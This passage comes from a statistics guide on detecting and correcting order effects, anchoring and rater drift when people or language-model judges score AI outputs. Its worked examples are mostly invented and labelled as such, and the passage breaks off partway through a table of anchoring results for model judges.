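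The effect of a rater's mood is harder to remove. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, simulated an observer who made left-or-right decisions using a threshold that drifted slowly. Earlier trials did not affect the observer's decisions, yet the observer seemed to repeat earlier choices, especially wrong ones. When the threshold was far from the correct place, the observer made more errors and kept favoring the same side. Similarly, a rater who is strict for half an hour will give a run of low scores, and each score will predict the next without influencing it.

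Other researchers had proposed correcting for drift by measuring how strongly each trial predicts the one before it, which it can't have influenced, and subtracting this from how strongly it predicts the one after it. Gupta and Brody found that this works if drift is the only thing connecting the trials, but often fails if earlier trials have a real effect on later ones. One simulated observer repeated choices that had been right and ignored those that had been wrong. After the correction, it seemed to switch after errors, even when there was no drift. Gupta and Brody recommend including the drift in the statistical model.

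Using the previous item's quality avoids much of this trouble because, when each rater sees the items in a random order, their mood can't affect which item came before. But the problem returns if the team analyses only items that followed one the rater judged correctly. A rater who gets a hard item right may already have been leaning towards that answer, and will probably still be leaning that way on the next item.

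*Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* argues that a person's response may show what they perceived more accurately than the stimulus does, which is a reason to use the previous response. A rater who was unusually impressed by a mediocre explanation may judge the next one against that impression. The previous item's average quality would miss this, so b may understate the influence of the rater's own opinion. However, b is still the better main measure because the order of the items was random, and the previous response belongs in a second analysis.

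The team can test the model by replacing the previous item with the next one, which can't have influenced the current score. *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins* reports this check for estimates of the number of coins on a screen, where people's errors were affected by the number shown on the previous trial but not the following one. If the next item appears to affect the score, the team should suspect a fault in the random ordering or the model.

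It is easy to overstate the influence of items further back in the sequence. In *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026) simulated people who were directly influenced only by their last response. In the worst case, the usual analysis still found an effect from two items back in 65% of simulations. Removing the effect of the last response reduced this to between 6% and 8%, close to the 5% expected by chance. In these simulations, the item two places back influenced the current response only through the response in between. Finding such an effect therefore does not by itself show that raters compared the current item with the one two places earlier.

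Random order also protects against mistakes in the regression model. *Does stimulus order affect central tendency and serial dependence* gives an example in which a participant reproduced distances. When successive distances were similar, responses appeared to shift away from the previous distance in a simple regression, but towards it once the researchers added the other predictors. When the order was random, both analyses showed a shift towards the previous distance.

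### Hidden repeats and drift

A hidden repeat can measure both random error and drift, a gradual change in how a rater judges. The team needs the first and second judgment of each repeated item and the position of both. For numerical scores:

drift = average of (second score − first score)

random error = standard deviation of those differences / √2

Dividing by √2 accounts for each difference containing the error from two scores. In an invented example, a rater scores 40 explanations twice. The second scores are 0.2 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.1. The random error in a single score is therefore about 0.8 points. The 95% interval for drift runs from about −0.15 to 0.55, so the rater may have become much more generous or slightly stricter.

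Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of writing style. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 passages from papers on natural language processing (NLP) and labelled each use of "rather than" as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which papers were older. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, the software showed 40 early passages again later, for 80 hidden repeats per annotator.

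| | First annotator | Second annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats that kept their label | 61 of 80 (76%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| "Annoying" labels in successive fifths of the work | 6%, 11%, 10%, 12%, 8% | 5%, 6%, 8%, 6%, 9% |

The overall consistency figures are weak evidence about annoyance, because most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The researchers checked for drift with McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. Neither result was significant (p = 1 and p = 0.5).

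This is weak evidence that the annotators' standards stayed the same. With only two changes, the second annotator's p-value could not have been below 0.5. A significant result requires at least six changes, even when all are in the same direction. For the first annotator, a rough 95% interval for the net change runs from −8 to +5 percentage points. This annotator found only about 9% of all uses annoying, so the test could easily have missed a large relative change.

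The repeats also couldn't detect a change between the two days, since both showings of each item were in the same batch. The second annotator found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no clear trend within either batch. The increase may be drift, but the batches contained different passages in different proportions. A team that spreads its work over several days should repeat some items from the first day on the last.

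Raters who remember an item when it comes up again as a hidden repeat will seem more consistent than they are. Also, if the team repeats only items with very high scores, the second scores will tend to be lower even without drift, because some of the first scores were high by chance. The team should choose the repeats at random from the whole scale.

Repeats can also help a team decide how much random error is acceptable. Each 100-item batch of translations that Mathur and colleagues analysed included 10 repeats and 10 deliberately damaged versions. Good raters scored the repeats similarly both times and scored the damaged versions lower than the originals. If a rater's two scores for the same translation differ as much as their scores for an original and its damaged version, their ratings are of little use.

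If the team included no repeats, it can look for changes in how raters use the labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured runs of identical labels from three annotators. The average run was 1.4 to 1.5 labels long in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply, a pattern the paper calls autopilot.

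Runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If three labels are equally common and their order is random, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label accounts for 60% and the others for 20% each, the average is 1.8. A team can check for this by shuffling each rater's labels within a batch many times. Only runs longer than those in the shuffled data suggest that raters are repeating themselves.

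Long sessions don't always lead to careless work. *Cascading Biases* (2022) measured five signs of shortcuts among people writing questions about passages, including working unusually fast and copying text. The average correlation between each sign and the number of examples a person had completed was between −0.09 and 0.02. But fatigue and growing skill may have cancelled out, and averaging across people can hide that some got worse while others improved. Plotting each person's results separately would help show these differences.

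### Does order change the comparison?

An order effect that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change which model scores highest. An order effect that changes the difference between the models, which statisticians call an interaction, is more serious. The table gives invented average scores for two models.

| Previous explanation | Old model | New model | New model's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
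| Weak | 4.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Strong | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

Scores are 0.4 points lower on average after a strong explanation, which alone wouldn't bias the comparison between models. But the new model's lead also shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, an interaction of 0.4. A team whose study used mostly strong explanations would underestimate the new model's lead after weak ones.

*Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods* (2019) gives an example of order affecting a comparison. People graded cells in microscope images with and without labels suggested by an algorithm. Those who started with the suggestions did better when they later worked without them, which the paper attributes to training. That order would make the algorithm's measured benefit too small.

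Zamaraeva and colleagues compared annoying phrases in papers from 2019 and 2026. They point out that random order spreads drift over both groups. This protects the comparison if both groups shift equally, but they may not. The first annotator found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second, while the figure for 2019 went from 0 of 143 to 4 of 100. The gap between the years therefore fell from 11.5 to 7.6 points. This change comes from only four labels, so it could be chance, but a test of the overall annoyance rate would not have measured the gap.

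To show that order effects differ between two models, the team has to test the interaction directly, because an order effect can be significant for one model and not for the other without the two effects differing significantly. Beck and colleagues estimated how labels changed over a batch of 50 tweets for two labels in five screen layouts, and five of the ten slopes were significant. From the first tweet to the last, the share labelled as hate speech fell by 5.8 percentage points in one layout (significant) and by 1.5 in another (not significant). The difference between these two slopes has a p-value of about 0.06, calculated from the published standard errors, even before allowing for the number of possible comparisons, so the data don't clearly show that the layouts had different order effects.

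### Ratings that aren't independent

Thirty scores from one rater contain less information than thirty scores from different people, because a generous rater scores everything higher. Treating one rater's scores as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a hypothetical study, 40 raters each give 30 scores, and half the raters start with one model and half with the other. If two scores from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of a comparison between the two groups is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as large as with independent scores, so the comparison is only as precise as one based on about 308 independent scores instead of 1,200.

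A mixed model deals with this by estimating how much raters and items vary. To compare two models in two orders, a team could use:

score = model + order + model × order + rater + item + error

The "model × order" term is the interaction. Each rater and each item needs its own baseline and, if possible, its own difference between the models, because some raters will like the new style more than others. Leaving out these individual differences can make the average difference look too certain.

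Clustered standard errors are a simpler option. The team fits an ordinary regression and then widens the confidence intervals to account for similar errors within each rater's scores. This works poorly with only a few raters, and it doesn't automatically account for similarities between ratings of the same item.

Items can also form clusters. In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, the uses that the second annotator labelled "annoying" were concentrated in certain papers. Of these uses, 24 pairs came from the same paper, compared with about 6 expected by chance. A team's analysis should account for any items that come from the same document or conversation.

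### How many raters does an order test need?

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. A study with enough raters to compare two models may have very little power to detect whether order changes the comparison.

Suppose 40 raters score both an old and a new model, half in each order, and the new model's lead in average score has a standard deviation of 1.0 across raters. If the mean lead is 0.4 points, the study has about a 70% chance of detecting it. If the lead is 0.4 points larger in one order than in the other, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 24%. Detecting this interaction with 80% power would take about 200 raters, compared with about 50 for a mean lead of the same size.

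These calculations assume a simple design. With unequal numbers of ratings, a coarse scale and variation between items, it is easier to use simulation:

1. Estimate from a pilot how much scores vary between raters, between items and at random.
2. Generate artificial ratings for the planned design, with an order effect just large enough to matter.
3. Run the planned analysis on the artificial ratings.
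4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

The team should then repeat the simulation with no order effect. The test should be significant in about 5% of runs, and a much higher figure means that the analysis produces too many false alarms. Estimates of variation from a small pilot are uncertain, so the team should also run the simulation with more variation than the pilot showed.

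Testing many order effects also raises the chance of a false positive. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and there are no real effects, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Choosing one main order test in advance is best. If the others also matter, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Zamaraeva and colleagues used it for about 640 grammatical patterns.

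The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a limit of 0.05 × rank / number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, then counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as discoveries. For example, if five tests for order effects gave p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30, the limits would be 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the first three results would count as discoveries.

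A correction like this reduces the risk of reporting effects that don't exist. But it also makes a team more likely to find no order effects, which is usually what a team checking its own study hopes for. The team should therefore also look at the size of each effect and its uncorrected interval.

### What a non-significant result means

Suppose a study with 96 raters finds that the new model leads by 0.3 points on average. Its lead is 0.15 points larger in one order than in the other, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.55 and a p-value of 0.46. Reporting that order made no difference would be wrong, because the results are compatible with a lead of almost 0.6 points in one order and almost zero in the other.

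Zamaraeva and colleagues avoided this mistake. They tested whether an especially silly use of the phrase made annotators more likely to be annoyed by the next five uses. They found no such effect, but noted that the test had little power because there were only six triggering passages.

To show that an order effect is too small to matter, the team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin, ideally before collecting the data. If a difference of 0.2 points between the orders wouldn't change any decision, the margin is ±0.2. The team then runs two tests at the 5% level, one to show that the effect is above −0.2 and one to show that it is below 0.2. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between those limits. The results in the table are invented.

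| Difference between orders | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of ±0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | −0.25 to 0.55 | −0.19 to 0.49 | The study can't tell |
| 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.17 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.53 | The effect is large enough to matter |

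With the same variation between raters as before, the team would need about 860 raters for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, even if order made no difference. Having each rater judge more items would reduce this number, but only up to a point, because raters also differ in how much they prefer one model. Many teams will have to report that their study can't rule out an order effect of a certain size.

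### When the order was recorded but not randomised

Some projects show items in the order they arrived, or start with those a model is least certain about. If scores then fall during the session, raters may have become stricter, but the later items may also have been worse. A larger sample won't separate these explanations.

A small follow-up study can help separate order effects from differences between the items. In a hypothetical project, scores average 5.2 in the first third of the list and 4.6 in the last third. The team takes a random sample of items from both parts and asks new raters to score them, each in a separate random order. If the new raters also score the early items 0.6 points higher, the items explain the whole difference. If they score them only 0.4 points higher, the remaining 0.2 points or so may be due to order. The estimate needs an uncertainty interval, and the new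 raters should be similar to the original ones.

When all raters see the items in the same order, hidden repeats can still reveal drift, because they compare earlier and later judgments of the same item. But they can't show whether the drift came from fatigue, learning or the particular items in between.

Accidental variation in item order can also help a team measure order effects. If raters joined the same queue at different points, some saw an item early in their session and others saw it late. The team can compare the two groups' scores, but should first check whether the groups differed in other ways. If the software saved only the time of each answer, the team can usually reconstruct the order from those times.

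## Correcting and reporting the results

A study team can remove an order or anchoring effect from its results if different raters saw different orders or anchors, because comparing their scores shows how large the effect was. If every rater saw the same anchor, no statistical method can separate the anchor's effect from the raters' own opinions.

### When every rater saw the same anchor

Suppose the instructions in the physics study told all the raters that earlier explanations had averaged 5, and the raters then gave the new model an average of 5.6 and the old one 4.8. Perhaps the 5 had no influence, or perhaps the raters would otherwise have given the new model a 6. Both possibilities fit the 5.6 equally well, however many raters took part.

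The best remedy is to have new raters score a sample of the same explanations, with a random half of the raters shown the sentence about the average. The difference between the two groups' scores estimates the sentence's effect. The team can use that estimate to correct the old scores if the new raters resemble the original ones.

If the team can't collect new data, it can state bounds. One simple assumption is that a score is a weighted average of the anchor and the score the rater would have given without it:

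observed score = (1 − w) × unanchored score + w × anchor

Under this assumption, w equals the anchoring index, and the unanchored score is (observed score − w × anchor) / (1 − w).

| Anchoring index (w) | New model, unanchored | Old model, unanchored | New model's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.60 | 4.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 5.75 | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 6.00 | 4.67 | 1.33 |

The upper limit of 0.4 is a judgment call. The index was 0.36 for the wheel of fortune and 0.22 for people who estimated protests with CrystalBall, but physics explanations may differ from both. Within these limits, the new model's unanchored score lies between 5.6 and 6.0, so the team can't tell whether the model would reach a target of 5.8. The team can still say that the new model is better, because anchoring towards 5 narrowed the gap without reversing it.

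Even that conclusion depends on the assumption that the anchor affected both models' scores equally strongly. If the observed scores were 5.6 for the new model and 5.4 for the old one, with w at 0 and 0.4 respectively, the unanchored scores would be 5.60 and 5.67, putting the old model slightly ahead. This could happen if the old model's explanations were harder to judge and raters relied more on the anchor.

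### Averaging and weighting the orders

If raters saw two models in different orders, the team can average the results from each order. In the earlier invented example, the new model led by 0.6 points among raters who saw it second and tied among those who saw it first, so its average lead was 0.3 points. The method requires random assignment and equal carryover in both directions.

If a software fault gave thirty raters the old model first and only ten the new model first, the plain average lead over all forty would be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45, which is 0.15 too high. To correct this, the team weights each rater by the intended share of raters in their order divided by the actual share. The weights are 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 in the larger group and 0.5/0.25 = 2 in the smaller one, which brings the average lead back to 0.3.

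Weighting reduces precision. If the lead has a standard deviation of 1.0 across raters, the weighted estimate from these forty people is only as precise as one from thirty people in a balanced study. Weighting also can't supply data for an order that nobody saw, and it may not help if the imbalance arose because people quit. For example, if impatient raters quit because they started with a long-winded model, giving extra weight to the patient ones who stayed won't recover the missing opinions.

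### Subtracting the effect of the previous item

When every rater saw a different sequence, the team can correct the ratings with a regression coefficient instead. In the scatterplot regression, each extra unit in the previous item's value raised the next rating by 0.073 points. Suppose system A's items followed items with an average value of 3, while system B's followed items with an average value of 1. A's lead is then 0.073 × (3 − 1) = 0.146 points too large.

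If A's observed lead is 0.30, the adjusted lead is 0.154. The coefficient is itself an estimate, so the team has to carry its uncertainty into the interval. The correction is twice the coefficient, and its standard error is therefore twice the coefficient's standard error. If the coefficient comes from separate data and the observed lead has a standard error of 0.08, the standard error of the adjusted lead is:

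√(0.08² + (2 × standard error of the coefficient)²)

| Analysis | A's lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 0.300 | 0.143 to 0.457 |
| Adjusted, coefficient's standard error 0.005 | 0.154 | −0.004 to 0.312 |
| Adjusted, coefficient's standard error 0.03 | 0.154 | −0.042 to 0.350 |

The published standard error, 0.005, is probably too small and applies only to coloured dots. The 0.03 is an invented allowance for both problems. If the team estimates the coefficient and the lead from the same ratings, their errors may be correlated. The team should then estimate both in one regression, or resample the raters many times and repeat the whole calculation each time.

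Correcting with the wrong model can make the result less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. If raters in this study show contrast, with a true coefficient of −0.073, A's real lead is 0.446 points. The order made the raw lead 0.146 points too low, and the correction doubles that error to 0.292.

Grouping items by topic can also make it look as if order affects the ratings when it doesn't. If both systems do better on easy topics, a good item will usually follow another good one. A regression that doesn't control for the current item's quality might then give a coefficient of 0.20, even if order has no effect on the raters. Subtracting 0.40 would turn a real lead of 0.30 into a deficit of 0.10.

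Correcting the scores adds noise even when the model is correct. If the estimated correction is unbiased and independent of the scores, it reduces the expected squared error only when the bias is larger than the correction's standard error. In the last row of the table, the bias is 0.146 and the correction's standard error is 0.06, so the adjustment is worth making. If the coefficient's standard error were 0.10, the correction's would be 0.20, and the team would do better on average to leave the scores uncorrected and report how large the bias might be.

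### Calibrating raters on shared items

If raters score different items, a generous rater can inflate the scores of the items they happened to get. To correct for this, the team can have everyone score the same few reference items, spread through the session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) analyses a study in which each participant rated ten odours, two of which were the same for everyone.

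Suppose a rater scores six reference explanations an average of 0.5 points higher than the other raters do. Subtracting 0.5 from all of that rater's scores could overcorrect or undercorrect, because six scores give only a rough estimate of the rater's generosity. If the random error in one score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.8/√6 = 0.33 points.

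The team can allow for this by subtracting only part of the difference. If raters' real generosity has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best fraction is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.33²), or about 0.7, so the team should subtract 0.35.

The method assumes that a rater is equally generous to every item throughout the session. It doesn't correct for an influence that all the raters share. If an anchor added 0.4 points to everyone's scores, it also added 0.4 to the average on the reference items, so each rater's difference from that average stayed the same. The team could calibrate against experts who never saw the anchor, provided a model's suggestions didn't influence the experts' scores either.

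Raters will probably agree more after calibration, but higher agreement doesn't show that their scores are more accurate. In the experiment by Santhanam and colleagues, groups that saw a reference answer worth 100 were generally more consistent than groups that didn't, and the researchers suspected that anchoring was the reason.

### Many-facet Rasch models

A many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of every output and the severity of every rater together, on a single scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give a version for outputs that raters score on several criteria. For each pair of neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5:

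log(chance of a 5 / chance of a 4) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold

The threshold is how hard it is to move up that step, and in this version each rater has their own thresholds. Suppose an explanation has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 is 0. A rater with a severity of 0.3 then has log-odds of 0.5 of choosing the 5 over the 4, which is a probability of about 62%. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.7, the probability is about 82%. Fitting the model means finding the quality and severity values that best explain many such choices.

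A correction can separate the strictness of raters from the quality of a model only if the raters score some of the same outputs. If one group scores only the old model and another scores only the new one, a strict group can't be distinguished from a bad model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough shared outputs to connect all the raters.

The researchers applied the method to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had published. Fifteen raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including models, human writers, and the first three sentences of each article. In the raw averages, the model T5 ranked first among the trained models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. They conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

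One reason to doubt this is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate Rasch model to each source, because a joint model had too little information to separate its parameters. Results from separate models can be compared only if their scales are linked, and the paper doesn't describe such a link. Nobody knows the true ranking of the summaries, so a changed ranking isn't evidence of a more accurate one. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

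A team that uses a Rasch model should convert the results back to the original scale, since few readers know what a quality of 1.0 means. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) converts its results for language learners' essays to a "fair average", the expected score from a rater of average severity. For example, if such a rater has a 10% chance of giving an essay a 4, a 50% chance of giving it a 5 and a 40% chance of giving it a 6, the fair average is 5.3.

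The team should also report how well the model fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists three useful checks: how far the predicted ratings are from the real ones, whether the estimates reliably separate good summaries from bad ones, and whether raters used every point on the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues against adding terms until a poor fit improves, because poor fit is information about the items, the raters or the concept. A rater whose scores don't fit may have understood the question differently, and the team could ask the rater about it.

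### Adding order to a Rasch model

A standard Rasch model has no term for order, so it can correct for a rater's general strictness but not for the influence of the previous item. Mignemi and colleagues add two terms. The first allows each rater's strictness to vary with the quality of the previous person or item. The second allows raters' ability to tell good from bad to improve or decline over the session.

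The researchers tested the model on simulated data, for which they knew the true quality. Each dataset had 30 people to assess and five raters, with three raters scoring each person on 30 questions. They generated ten datasets for each of four situations. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) in the estimated quality.

| Invented data | Model without order terms | Model with order terms |
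| --- | --- | --- |
| No order effects, one cluster of ability | 0.709 | 0.744 |
| No order effects, two clusters | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| Order effects, one cluster | 0.885 | 0.751 |
| Order effects, two clusters | 1.033 | 0.840 |

The order terms reduced the error by 15% to 19% when there was an order effect, and increased it by 2% to 5% when there was none. But the simulated effects were very large. For three of the five raters, the previous person's quality had 50% to 100% as much influence on a score as the current person's quality, compared with about 7% in the scatterplot study. With an effect that small, the benefit would be much smaller and might not outweigh the error that the extra terms can add. The test was also easy, because the researchers generated the data from the model they were testing.

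On real data, the results were less clear. In the smell study, the model with order terms predicted ratings slightly better than the one without. Some raters seemed to show strong effects from the previous odour, but the intervals for those raters included zero. In a second dataset, from a clinical exam for dental students, nobody had recorded the order in which raters watched the students. The researchers used the order of rows in the data file instead, and found no clear effect of the previous student.

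### Combining labels from biased raters

Rasch models suit ratings on a scale. For labels such as "error" and "no error", teams often use a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed in 1979. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

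The team can correct for order by letting a rater's error rates depend on the items that came before. Suppose 40% of explanations contain an error. Rater 1 flags 90% of the faulty explanations, 30% of the sound ones that come straight after a faulty one, and 10% of the other sound ones. Rater 2 flags 70% of faulty explanations and 5% of sound ones, whatever the order.

If only Rater 1 flags an explanation and the previous one was faulty, the odds of a real error are (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.3) × (0.3/0.95) = 0.63, a probability of 39%. If the previous explanation was sound, Rater 1's flag is stronger evidence. The odds rise to 1.89, a probability of 65%, so the same two verdicts lead to a different label.

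The method assumes that each item has one correct label and that raters make their mistakes independently. With two possible labels and no known answers, it also needs at least three raters. Three raters can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. These are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of faulty items. Letting the error rates depend on order adds unknowns, so the team needs more data.

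The method fails when raters share the same mistakes. If all the raters copy a model that is right 70% of the time, they agree perfectly, and the calculation treats them as perfect raters. A team should test the method on its own data before relying on it. It can plant some items with known answers, leave those answers out of the calculation, and count how many the calculation recovers. The planted items have to resemble the rest of the data, including the difficult items.

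### Disagreement that isn't error

Suppose that 70 raters find a joke harmless and 30 find it offensive, and that the same 30 people object to similar jokes throughout the study. An aggregation method that assumes each joke has a single correct label will estimate a high error rate for these 30 people and give their ratings less weight. The corrected labels will look cleaner but will leave out a minority opinion.

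*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes an alternative method for scoring texts that may be racist. The method groups raters whose answers follow a similar pattern and gives each text a severity score for each group. Readers can then see which texts the groups disagree about.

The same question arises with the five screen layouts that Kern and colleagues compared. If each tweet has one correct label, the differences in labels between layouts are errors. If labels from different layouts are equally valid, there is nothing to correct, and the team's choice of layout partly determines what "offensive" means. Kern and colleagues leave the question open, but they point out that a team should document the layout especially carefully when nobody can determine a correct label.

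If raters are randomly assigned to an order, and those in one order find more tweets offensive than those in another, lasting differences of opinion are an unlikely explanation, because each opinion should be about equally common in both groups. The team can average the ratings across orders. If raters within one order disagree, and each gives the same answer when a tweet is repeated without notice, they probably hold different opinions or use the scale differently.

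One rater may give low scores out of habit, and another because she cares more about mistakes in the physics. A severity adjustment changes both raters' scores in the same way, so it is worth reading some of a strict rater's comments before adjusting her scores.

### Choosing the correction in advance

In the worked example, the interval for the raw lead of 0.30 excludes zero, but the interval for the adjusted lead of 0.154 doesn't. A team will easily find reasons to trust whichever figure supports the result it wants. Trying four analyses and reporting the favourite could raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to as much as 19%, though the increase is usually smaller because all four use the same ratings.

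The solution is to choose the main analysis and write down its exact formula before collecting data. If the team did not do this, someone can replace the systems' names with random letters before anyone compares the corrections. Adjusting only if the order effect is significant is unsafe because it has the same weakness as the two-step test for carryover.

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, also advise teams to decide before data collection how much bias is too much. Their checklist, adapted from one that Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues wrote for business decisions, has twelve questions, each about a different bias. The questions cover, for example, whether raters might rely too heavily on a reference point, whether they can see other people's judgments, and whether their pay gives them a reason to favour certain answers.

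The researchers tried the checklist on their own study, in which people judged whether web pages supported or opposed something, such as zoos. They suspected that a person's first judgment might influence the later ones. In a pilot with 109 people, first judgments correlated at 0.31 with the average of the same person's later judgments. They then removed ambiguous pages and recruited more experienced raters. In the main study, with 56 people, the correlation was 0.04.

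This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the redesign removed an anchoring effect. Someone who tends to see support everywhere will give high first and later judgments without any anchoring. The main study was also small. A rough 95% interval for its correlation runs from −0.23 to 0.30, and the difference between the two studies could be chance (p ≈ 0.1). Removing the ambiguous pages made the task easier, and it means the final labels can't show how people judge such pages.

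### What to put in the report

Draws and colleagues also applied the checklist to 27 papers from a crowdsourcing conference. They judged that anchoring could have affected 81% of the studies, though they didn't test whether it had. Only eight of the papers discussed any cognitive bias as a possible problem.

Readers often can't judge the risk because reports leave out the details. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021), in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, examined 171 papers, interviewed ten specialists, and wrote a checklist of what to report. It covers the people who commission the task, the experimental design, the raters, the task itself, the quality checks and the outcome. One detail that matters, they note, is whether each condition was posted as a separate job on a crowdsourcing site. Researchers often do this, and people may then choose the condition they prefer,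 which undermines random assignment.

For anchoring and order effects, a report should include:

- the full instructions, practice items and examples, and a picture of every screen
- how the software chose each rater's order, and how many raters started and finished each one
- what raters saw before each judgment, including any model answers, scores or confidence figures
- the rule for excluding raters or ratings, when the team made it, and the results without exclusions
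- the planned analysis, with a list of anything the team changed later
- the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater and the position of each item, if the raters have agreed to this

Publishing individual ratings lets other people ask questions that the original team didn't think of. Kern and colleagues published theirs, along with their analysis code.

The results should show the raw figure, the adjusted figure, and each order separately. This is how the team with the software fault might report its comparison:

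| Raters | Number | New model's lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model first | 30 | 0.60 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| New model first | 10 | 0.00 | −0.62 to 0.62 |
| Everyone, raw | 40 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.76 |
| Everyone, orders weighted equally | 40 | 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.66 |

This table shows that the raw result depends heavily on the larger group, and that the smaller group is too small to support much of a conclusion on its own. If the team had published only the third row, the new model would have looked like a clear winner.

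### Auditing a report

Here is an invented report of the kind that often appears with a new model:

> We compared our new physics tutor with the old one. Forty people recruited online rated the helpfulness of 30 explanations, 15 from each tutor, on a scale from 1 to 7. The explanations appeared in random order. Above each one, raters saw the tutor's average score from our pilot study (5.4 for the new tutor and 4.2 for the old one). We removed six careless raters and adjusted the scores for rater severity. The new tutor scored 0.4 points higher (p = 0.01). Order had no effect (p = 0.35).

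The report leaves out a good deal, but only some of it matters.

| Missing from the report | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores from raters who didn't see the pilot averages | Fatal | Every rater saw a higher number for the new tutor, so nobody can separate the number's influence from the tutor's quality. |
| Whether both tutors explained the same problems | Repairable, unless the new tutor had easier ones | The team can look this up. If the new tutor had easier problems, the comparison needs new explanations and new ratings. |
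| Whether each rater had a separate random order | Repairable | The team can check the saved orders and compare what came before each tutor's explanations. |
| The rule for removing six raters | Repairable | The team can publish the rule and the result with all forty raters, if it kept their scores. |
| The unadjusted lead | Repairable | Each rater scored both tutors, so severity should mostly cancel out. A large difference between the raw and adjusted leads would need explaining. |
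| Whether the p-value allows for 30 scores from each person | Repairable | The team can reanalyse the same scores. |
| An interval for the order effect | Repairable | A p-value of 0.35 doesn't show that order had no effect. |
| The exact question and scale labels | Repairable | The team can publish the form. |
| A plan written before the study | Partly repairable | It is too late to write one, but the team can show the result under every reasonable analysis. |
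| The brand of survey software | Harmless | Both tutors' scores came from the same software, and pictures of the screens would tell readers more. |
| The raters' pay | Harmless for this comparison | The same people scored both tutors for the same pay, though anyone repeating the study would want to know it. |

The pilot averages could account for the new tutor's entire measured lead of 0.4 points. They differ by 1.2 points, so by the weighted-average formula from the start of this section, the tutor's real lead is (0.4 − 1.2w)/(1 − w), which is zero when w is 0.33. That weight is slightly less than the anchoring index for a random number from a wheel of fortune, and a tutor's previous score is a much more believable hint. Raters may have been sensible to use the previous scores, but if they did, the new study partly repeats the pilot's result.

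The team can recruit new raters and reuse its explanations and its form, without the line that gives the averages. If it shows the averages to a random half of the raters, it can also find out how much of the original 0.4 points came from that line.

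## Using language models as judges

Replacing human raters with a model judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, may not avoid these problems. A model judge doesn't tire, and it can score each item without having seen any other. But anything in its prompt can influence its verdict, and prompts often include earlier scores, other items, or two answers in a particular order.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

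*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model judges on 20 fixed answers, scored from 0 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. The anchored prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a randomly chosen prior score between 0 and 3.99. Each judge scored every answer 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings.

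| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
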